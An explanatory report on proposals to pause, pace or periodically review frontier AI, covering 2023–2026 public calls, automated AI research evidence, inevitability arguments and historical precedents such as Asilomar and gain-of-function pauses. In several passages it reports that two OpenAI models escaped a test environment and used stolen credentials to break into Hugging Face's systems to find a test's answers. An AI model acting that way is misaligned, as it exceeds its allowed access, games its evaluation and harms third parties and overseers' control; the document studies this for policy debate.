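# Pausing and regularly reviewing the progress of frontier AI

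## What do people mean by pausing, slowing or reviewing AI progress?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached, whether or not the public can use it. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and eventually the heads of several of those companies have proposed stopping the work for a while, slowing it down, or subjecting it to regular outside checks. These proposals have different aims and drawbacks, but people often call all of them a "pause", which makes it hard to tell what somebody supports or opposes.

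### How a company makes a frontier model

Training a frontier model takes computing power, or "compute", from huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. It learns through small adjustments to its weights, the numerical settings that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, calls its digital "brain". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so companies guard the weights closely. Later training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the weights are adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. Developers also try to align the model, which means getting it to behave as people intend.

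After training a model, a company tests it and often has its own staff work with it before releasing it, if it releases it at all. A rule could therefore apply before pretraining, before internal use or before release. The choice matters because a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the more capable model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

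### When AI does the research

Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Automated AI research means using AI models to do that work. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark gave figures from inside the company. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, for about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen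 the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People still had a clear advantage in choosing which problems are worth working on.

If this goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build better models, which then help to build still better ones. Favaro and Clark use the term strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and by that standard they wrote "We are not there yet". Three months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. He was using the term more loosely, for a partial loop in which AI speeds up the work but people still direct it.

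Some researchers think this is overblown. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that progress might speed up or might not. Newer evidence favours a speed-up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This doubling is a real acceleration, but far from a runaway loop. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to AI itself.

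### Five different proposals

| Proposal | What stops | For whom | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until conditions are met | Development of a whole class of AI, usually superintelligence | Everyone, ideally worldwide | Until the conditions hold | Governments, by law or treaty |
| Pause with an end date | Training above a stated level of capability | All frontier developers, or one company acting alone | A period fixed at the start | Companies or governments, once, at the start |
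| Pause set off by a trigger | Nothing at first; then whatever work the rule names | The developer that meets the trigger, or every party to an agreement | Until safeguards meet a set standard | Whoever judges the test: company, auditor or regulator |
| Pacing | Nothing; work runs below its maximum speed | Companies at or near the frontier | Open-ended | Companies by choice, or governments through speed limits |
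| Periodic review | Nothing, unless the reviewers have the power to stop work | Every developer that the review covers | It recurs on a schedule or at milestones | Reviewers, who may only report or may also block |

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is the leading example of a call for a ban until conditions are met. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. Ordinary AI products would stay on sale. The signatories did not name anyone to judge when a consensus exists. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt argued that governments should settle the matter by international agreement, with Britain in the lead.

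The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of "at least" six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Most people remember this as a pause with an end date, though the letter set only a minimum length.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme for a pause set off by a trigger. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops certain research and development, and other developers stop related work once they hear of the failure. Everyone resumes only after putting adequate precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to run this, from voluntary pausing under public pressure to a legal duty, so the scheme leaves open who makes the final decision.

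Amodei (2026) gives the fullest statement of pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and insists that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under this proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. One measure is a waiting period before companies may use a new model to help improve later ones.

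Periodic reviews can follow a calendar or be triggered by events. Amodei has since proposed reviews triggered by events: companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Because an assessment alone wouldn't stop a company from going ahead, he would add mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, these testers could block both releases and internal training.

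The proposals differ most clearly when experts disagree. Under a ban, work stays stopped while they disagree, because those who want to build superintelligence must first win the consensus. Under a trigger, work will tend to continue while experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A dated pause ends on its set date, whatever anyone has learned by then. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Most public calls so far have left out at least one of these.

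### A hard case: the delayed release

Suppose a company keeps selling its current model and training a successor, but holds the successor back from customers. Many newspapers would report this as a pause, but it would violate a six-month pause on training, and also a ban if the successor fell into the banned class. Under a trigger, the company would comply if the rule covered only release, but not if it covered training. The delay could also result from a periodic review, if the reviewers had examined the model and refused to allow its release.

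Delaying a new model's release may not slow AI progress if the company's staff can use the model to help build the next one as soon as training ends. Chips that would have served customers also become available for research. "Release delay" is therefore a more accurate name than "pacing" in such cases. A delay can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals and give defenders time to fix weaknesses, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

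Anthropic came close to this case on 30 November 2026, and the coverage shows how easily the terms get confused. Amodei announced a release delay: the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, improve. He also announced a training delay, with pretraining of the next generation starting in January at the earliest instead of November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the hold on releases, while Nolan's article has a headline about a paused release above a text about postponed training. "Pacing" describes the postponed training better than "pausing", because Amodei did not announce a halt to the rest of Anthropic's frontier work. It could also be called a very small pause with an end date, since one run at one company waits at least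 six weeks.

### The public calls, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause voluntarily. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months of the letter.

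In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing down had "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the time. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and compared studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. His argument is fair for technical research but weaker for institutions. Favaro and Clark observe that arms-control verification took decades to build, and governments could have begun similar work while models were still weak.

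The Statement on Superintelligence shifted the focus from the next model to superintelligence itself. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. That same month, Amodei still called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable".

After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government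 to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories' reason was that no company or country could risk slowing down alone, and they did not ask any company to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause"; they wanted the option of slowing later. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI warned of an "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI's ability to create better AI becomes critical, and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

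On 12 September Amodei, who had earlier asked for the option to slow down, called for an actual slowdown. His reasons were that AI's growing part in building AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the direction within nine hours. Berkowitz also noted a less noble motive, since Congress was growing restless and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

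Some critics objected to slowing down, while others objected to letting the industry regulate itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips and so had an interest in speed, advised "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the idea that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company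 then winning the race.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, which was at least the kind of voluntary step that Sacks had demanded. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Later that day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with proof of safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

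Amodei still rejects a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In June, his colleagues Favaro and Clark had sounded more open to a pause, writing that they expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if its rivals verifiably did so too. But their positions are closer than they look, because one of the legal rules Amodei proposes under the heading of pacing would block the training of a model that reaches certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. This would amount to a conditional pause, applied to one model at a time.

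## Is it already too late to slow or reverse AI progress?

Amodei's claim that a general halt is "infeasible" is a version of an argument that long predates his company. The argument is that people cannot stop a technology this useful, so there is little point in debating whether they should. A newer version is that it is also too late to stop, because AI has begun to build itself. If either version is right, there is no reason to design triggers or reviews.

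### Why some people think nobody can stop it

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years. He called their arrival the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would then stop working. He thought that if the Singularity was possible, it would happen, even if every government were "in deadly fear of it". Advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that passing laws against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge argued from incentives rather than real cases, and the only such laws he mentioned came from fiction.

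Vinge did leave some room for choice. He wrote that people start the process and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", much as a small push sets off an avalanche. He admitted that nobody may know which push is the right one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a more exact version, the Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Even if nobody funds a particular capability, researchers may reach it by an indirect route, or instruments and understanding may improve until "even a tiny effort" is enough. Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false, since a capability might be physically possible but too hard ever to develop, or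 people might never develop it although they could.

Bostrom's conjecture includes no dates, so someone could fully accept it and still support a twenty-year pause. Bostrom accepted that funding decisions make some capabilities arrive sooner than others, and that the order in which capabilities arrive, the laws in force and people's choices may all affect the results.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes how competition could make technological change inevitable, a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Countries compete for wealth and military power, and those that pass up a useful technology fall behind their rivals or end up copying them. Competition thus pushes societies onto the same path, whatever their people want. But Dafoe thinks that this view and the opposite view, that people shape technology as they choose, can both be right, depending mainly on the scale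 one considers. Even if a century of rivalry between states has only one likely outcome, a handful of companies may have a lot of freedom over the next few years.

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in security studies, applied similar reasoning to AI in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He considered the more careful proposal for a pause, in which agreed thresholds would trigger a slowdown verified among the few developers at the frontier. He thinks it would fail because each country would have to slow down while a rival might be secretly racing ahead. He still concluded that "the determinism is partial". In his view, rivalry has largely settled whether the race continues, but governments can still decide how to run it.

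Put together, the case for inevitability runs like this:

1. Nobody can uninvent the knowledge of how to build powerful AI.
2. Every company and country that can build it gains by going on, whatever the others do.
3. Someone will therefore always defect from an agreement to stop.
4. So nobody can slow or reverse AI progress.

### Nobody can uninvent the knowledge

Nobody can reverse the spread of AI methods and models that are already public. Thousands of people know the published training methods, and once a company has released a model's weights for download, copies will survive any law. But this doesn't settle whether further progress can be slowed.

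A developer can still switch off a model whose weights stay on its own servers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company disabled them for everyone. Amir cites this as a sign of futility, since Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability in question. He has a point about the vulnerability, but the government still took the models out of use.

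Even if AI progress cannot be reversed, it could still be slowed. The next frontier model does not exist yet, and building it takes chips, electricity and staff. Favaro and Clark at Anthropic describe large-scale research progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a team can run and how quickly. People who know the method but lack the chips cannot build the next model, which is the step a pause would restrict.

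Amir's other example is the American export controls on advanced chips. Within a year of the US tightening them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, hardware that the controls were meant to block. So the controls did not stop China, but we can't tell from the phone whether they slowed China down.

High costs give only temporary protection. As Bostrom's mechanism implies, better methods and chips make any given capability easier to achieve, so a limit that has to bind a handful of companies now might have to bind hundreds later. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises the related objection that no agreement could cover all the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups working on AI. Most of them are far from the frontier, though, so the objection is rather weak against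 a delay of a year or two, even if it is strong against holding AI at today's level for ever.

### Every actor gains by going on

There is good evidence that rivalry puts pressure on states to adopt new technology. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries do so partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. But on their account this pressure depends on the structure of the international system, so it can change. They also studied how states adopt technology, most of it invented abroad, which is a different decision from whether to push the frontier.

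The premise requires the stronger condition that continuing is the best choice whatever anyone else does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. This describes a developer that expects its next model to be both profitable and safe. But a developer that fears losing control of the model may prefer to stop if the others stop and continue if they continue, because winning the race may mean being the first to suffer an accident. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

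Favaro and Clark described an assurance game when they wrote that they would expect Anthropic to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. A company can promise this in the belief that it will never have to deliver. But whether the race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma matters for policy. The obstacle in an assurance game is distrust, which inspectors can reduce, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each party still wants to cheat after inspectors have shown that nobody else is cheating.

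Some kinds of restraint benefit whoever adopts them, even if nobody else does. Amir gives the example of requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force, because an army whose weapons can escalate without permission endangers itself first. A company has a similar reason to contain its own models during tests.

People also continue projects for reasons that have little to do with gain. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had worked on the programming language Java, gave an example in Wired (2000). Fear that Hitler might get an atomic bomb drove the American effort to build one, but the project continued after Germany's defeat. Joy thought momentum was the more likely reason, as the first test was close. If he was right, the premise is wrong about motives, but that would not make stopping any easier.

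### Someone will always defect

Given enough participants and enough time, someone will probably defect from a pause. Favaro and Clark point out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. The important question is how much of the pause's effect one defection would undo.

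An agreement to stop frontier AI development can slow progress even if some developers don't comply, as long as none of them is close to the frontier. Suppose the leading companies are a year ahead of the best developer outside the agreement. If they stop and the outsider continues at its old speed, the frontier won't advance until the outsider reaches it a year later. The agreement would delay further progress by a year, though it wouldn't prevent it. If the lead were only two months, the delay would be two months. Theft could shorten the delay, since an outsider with stolen weights would catch up at once.

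A permanent ban is more fragile, because if building a machine once could do irreparable harm, a single defector may defeat the ban's purpose. Vinge had this kind of ban in mind when he remarked that someone else would get there first. His remark is a prediction about who builds the machine, and the date could still move by years. So the three premises, even where they hold, do not show that nobody can slow AI down.

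### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a separate difficulty, which is timing. His best-known line is "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, he went on, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car, whose design and use people could easily have altered in 1908, when no one could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that change becomes harder because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

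Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 fits the early half of this dilemma. The worry now is that we have reached the late half. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, received roughly a billion commits, or saved changes to code, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, which Favaro and Clark cite as part of the surge in AI-written code. Taking AI coding tools away would be painful, but programmers depend on models that already exist. If the next model came a year late, they would lose only the improvement. Investors who have paid for data centres in the hope of better models would lose more, so they have more reason to resist a delay.

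Joy wanted to act before that point. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because companies were developing them for profit, with no government in charge. He proposed "relinquishment", or holding back dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", according to a news report on the site of IATP, an American farm-policy institute. He cited the US decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent, and thought verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

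A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), called it arrogant to think that human logic can anticipate the effects of research. This turns Collingridge's early problem into an argument for carrying on. The argument works only if the unforeseen effects are likely to be mild, and someone who cannot foresee them cannot know that. A more practical weakness of Joy's plan is that outsiders can detect a giant data centre far more easily than a line of thought, and codes of ethics mainly restrain scrupulous people.

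Collingridge's advice for keeping control was to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it to pay for without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. But partial forecasts are possible. Croy noted that people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a car in 1908. Likewise, a new frontier model may surprise its developers, but they can base forecasts on the good deal they know about its predecessor.

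Experience since 1980 also counts against fatalism. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have managed many risks, including those of civil aviation and nuclear power, far better than the dilemma would suggest. Severe reactor accidents are rare and hard to calculate in advance, but the danger is concentrated in a small number of facilities run by competent organisations, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Frontier AI training is similarly concentrated.

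In other respects AI looks more like the article's hard cases, which include capabilities that are loosely defined and harms that depend on how people respond to an innovation. Reactor operators also learn from long experience with stable designs, and a major innovation sets that learning back. But AI companies release new models every few months. Slower releases would ease Collingridge's problem, because developers and regulators would learn more from each model before the next one arrived.

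### What is the evidence that the transition has begun?

In June 2025 Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Fortune, 2025). An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can come back. Fortune explained that people in AI use "takeoff" to mean the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Some readers accused Altman of hype.

*The Gentle Singularity* was milder than its most famous line. Altman conceded that people using AI tools to build better AI is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He called this use of AI tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described an economic loop in which the value AI creates pays for more infrastructure to run it.

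A year later, Altman and Musk both said that humanity was "in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Musk added that AI was already superhuman at many things. Vinge had used the term for something stronger, a greater-than-human intelligence that drives progress, but Axios noted that people still choose the research goals.

Favaro and Clark supply much of the detailed evidence, which comes from inside Anthropic. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it measures only the quantity of code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers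 can overestimate such gains.

A repeated test avoids both problems. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, but the comparison between models is fair.

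Models are also getting better at deciding what to try next, though this is harder to measure. Anthropic's team found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choices 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, the following April, 64% of the time. But the team had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

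Even if AI does most tasks very fast, overall progress may not be very fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, making a share *p* of the work *s* times faster makes the whole process 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does 80% of the work 10 times faster, the whole process runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the process would run only five times faster, because people would still do the remaining fifth at their old speed. Anthropic has already run into this problem, since its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. But the limit rises steeply as the human share shrinks, to 20 times when AI does 95% of the work and 100 times when it does 99%, so overall speed depends heavily on the last few tasks that people still do.

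The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the claims behind the employees' statement of July 2026. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. The length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months, and in a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028.

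IFP was much less sure that automation is already speeding up AI in general. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, but independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP also thought full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

Favaro and Clark treat the seven-month doubling time as an older trend and put the recent figure at about four months. Starting from 12-hour tasks, a year of growth would lead to tasks of about 39 hours at the older rate and 96 hours at the recent one. Timing may explain some of the disagreement about acceleration. Amodei dates the acceleration to "roughly this summer", so data that end in August would barely show it. METR's review of Anthropic's progress came later, in autumn, and supports him.

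Fudan University collected the main objections to Anthropic's evidence in June. The AI specialist Gary Marcus called it a "bait and switch", because the data concern programming tools that work under human oversight, which is far from autonomous self-improvement. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that today's language models lack physical understanding and that real-world delays would limit any self-improvement loop. The Fudan analysts added that Anthropic had a motive, since it had filed for a stock-market listing three days before it published and its figures also advertised its technical lead. Marcus is right about the distinction, though Favaro and Clark draw it themselves. The motive is a good reason to give METR's figures more weight than Anthropic's, but METR also found a speed-up.

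Others question what would follow even if AI research were automated. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Favaro and Clark partly agree, writing that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". This is less reassuring for harms that don't need an institution's cooperation, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

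The researcher Ege Erdil also expects a longer wait. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. That median would leave more than a decade to slow down, but a 20% chance within little more than two years is high for someone who expects a longer wait.

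### What "begun" would mean for a pause

Altman's event horizon metaphor conflates three claims with different consequences: that capabilities have spread, that the feedback loop is running, and that society is committed.

Capabilities have already spread, and Favaro and Clark expect major changes even if models never improve again. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and defenders have trouble patching them fast enough. A pause in training would let people prepare for a fixed set of capabilities instead of a growing one, though it would not fix those flaws or recall any model. Favaro and Clark write that, of the futures they consider, the one in which progress stalls would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. They don't expect progress to stall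 by itself, but a pause would be a deliberate attempt to stall it.

The feedback loop in which AI helps develop better AI is partly running, though people are still involved. If a company stopped its big training runs but kept thousands of agents working on better algorithms, it could make up much of the lost progress as soon as the pause ended. A serious pause would therefore also have to limit how companies use their models internally.

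A pause would still be possible after recursive self-improvement has begun. Favaro and Clark expect the pace of full recursive self-improvement to depend on compute and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. Compute is hardware that its owners can switch off, which could stop the process at least while the models have no copies running elsewhere. IFP's version of pacing is meant for this situation. Policymakers would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and give any company that crossed one incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety work.

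The claim that society is committed to AI progress and can no longer choose otherwise is the only one that would rule out a pause, and it has the least evidence behind it. No benchmark can establish it, because it is about what people will do. Heavy investment and international rivalry support it, but the executives who endorsed slowing down in September are evidence against it, as is Anthropic's postponed training run, small as that was. Believing the claim can also help make it true, since a government that thinks nobody can stop has no reason to pay for the inspections that would make stopping possible. IFP, by contrast, worries about a public backlash. If automated AI research does serious harm before anyone has prepared a careful response, it expects voters and politicians to demand action, and perhaps to get something as blunt as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

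## What does history show about technologies that were slowed or abandoned?

Scientists and governments have held back many technologies that people wanted to build. Some restraints lasted decades, while others collapsed within a few years. The differences between them are the best evidence available on what makes a pause last.

### Genetic engineering stops for seven months

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made the first recombinant DNA, a molecule spliced together from the DNA of two unrelated species. It included DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another institution, worried about the obvious next step of putting the molecule into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule out a danger to his staff, so he held off. In 1972 his graduate student Janet Mertz found a much easier way to splice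 DNA, then destroyed her samples instead of putting them into bacteria.

After Berg's laboratory gave up its lead in gene cloning, others went ahead. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer took up the new method, using bacterial genes rather than a tumour virus. They cloned genes in March 1973 and became the legal inventors of the technology.

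A collective halt worked better. On 26 July 1974, Berg and other leading researchers published a letter in Science asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. They were most worried about putting genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small, its members wanted to publish, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most American projects and could withdraw the money.

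The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants agreed to resume work under strict rules, and in July 1976 the NIH issued detailed rules that matched precautions to risk. Some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments required airlocks and protective clothing. The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were minimal.

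Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, judged the episode a success because scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. *Scientific slop* is more critical, arguing that scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew. Both accounts could be right. The danger turned out to be small, so nobody knows whether the rules would have survived competition if the danger had been large.

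The halt also did little commercial harm. Newspapers were already predicting "bacterial factories" for insulin in 1974, but genetic engineering did not yield a steady flow of products until the mid-1980s. Rules may even have helped the industry later. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation around Boston enabled commercial biotechnology there. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, because they often involved economic self-interest and entrenched opposition from the start.

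### Fifteen years of arguing about dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The controversial kind makes dangerous pathogens more infectious or more harmful. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams caused an outcry by making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year.

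In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for selected gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming the projects it thought the pause covered. The pause had no set end date and lasted until December 2017, when the US health department published a framework for reviewing such projects one by one.

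The pause's weak point was its definition of which research it covered. One NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. Critics later argued that the pause should have covered it. Others answered that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced anything, and the NIH reportedly agreed. The pause also did not apply to work without federal money, and by one estimate a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done in the private sector. It is hard to say whether the pause prevented any accidents, because nobody collects all the reports of laboratory incidents in one place.

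The rules have changed repeatedly since. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to end funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. About 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 were still suspended in September 2026, and roughly half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

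The United States Government's new policy (2026) bans federal funding for work likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be severe. An independent body reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers state that their work is harmless. A researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the ban still doesn't cover privately funded research, and it mostly exempts work done purely on computers, including the design of new pathogens.

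Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, criticized the policy, saying that in practice it could be too loose as well as too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's broad categories, which it said would impede the country's response to outbreaks. A rule against "dangerous capabilities" in AI would lead to the same disputes about what the term covers.

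### Nuclear tests stop, then resume at record scale

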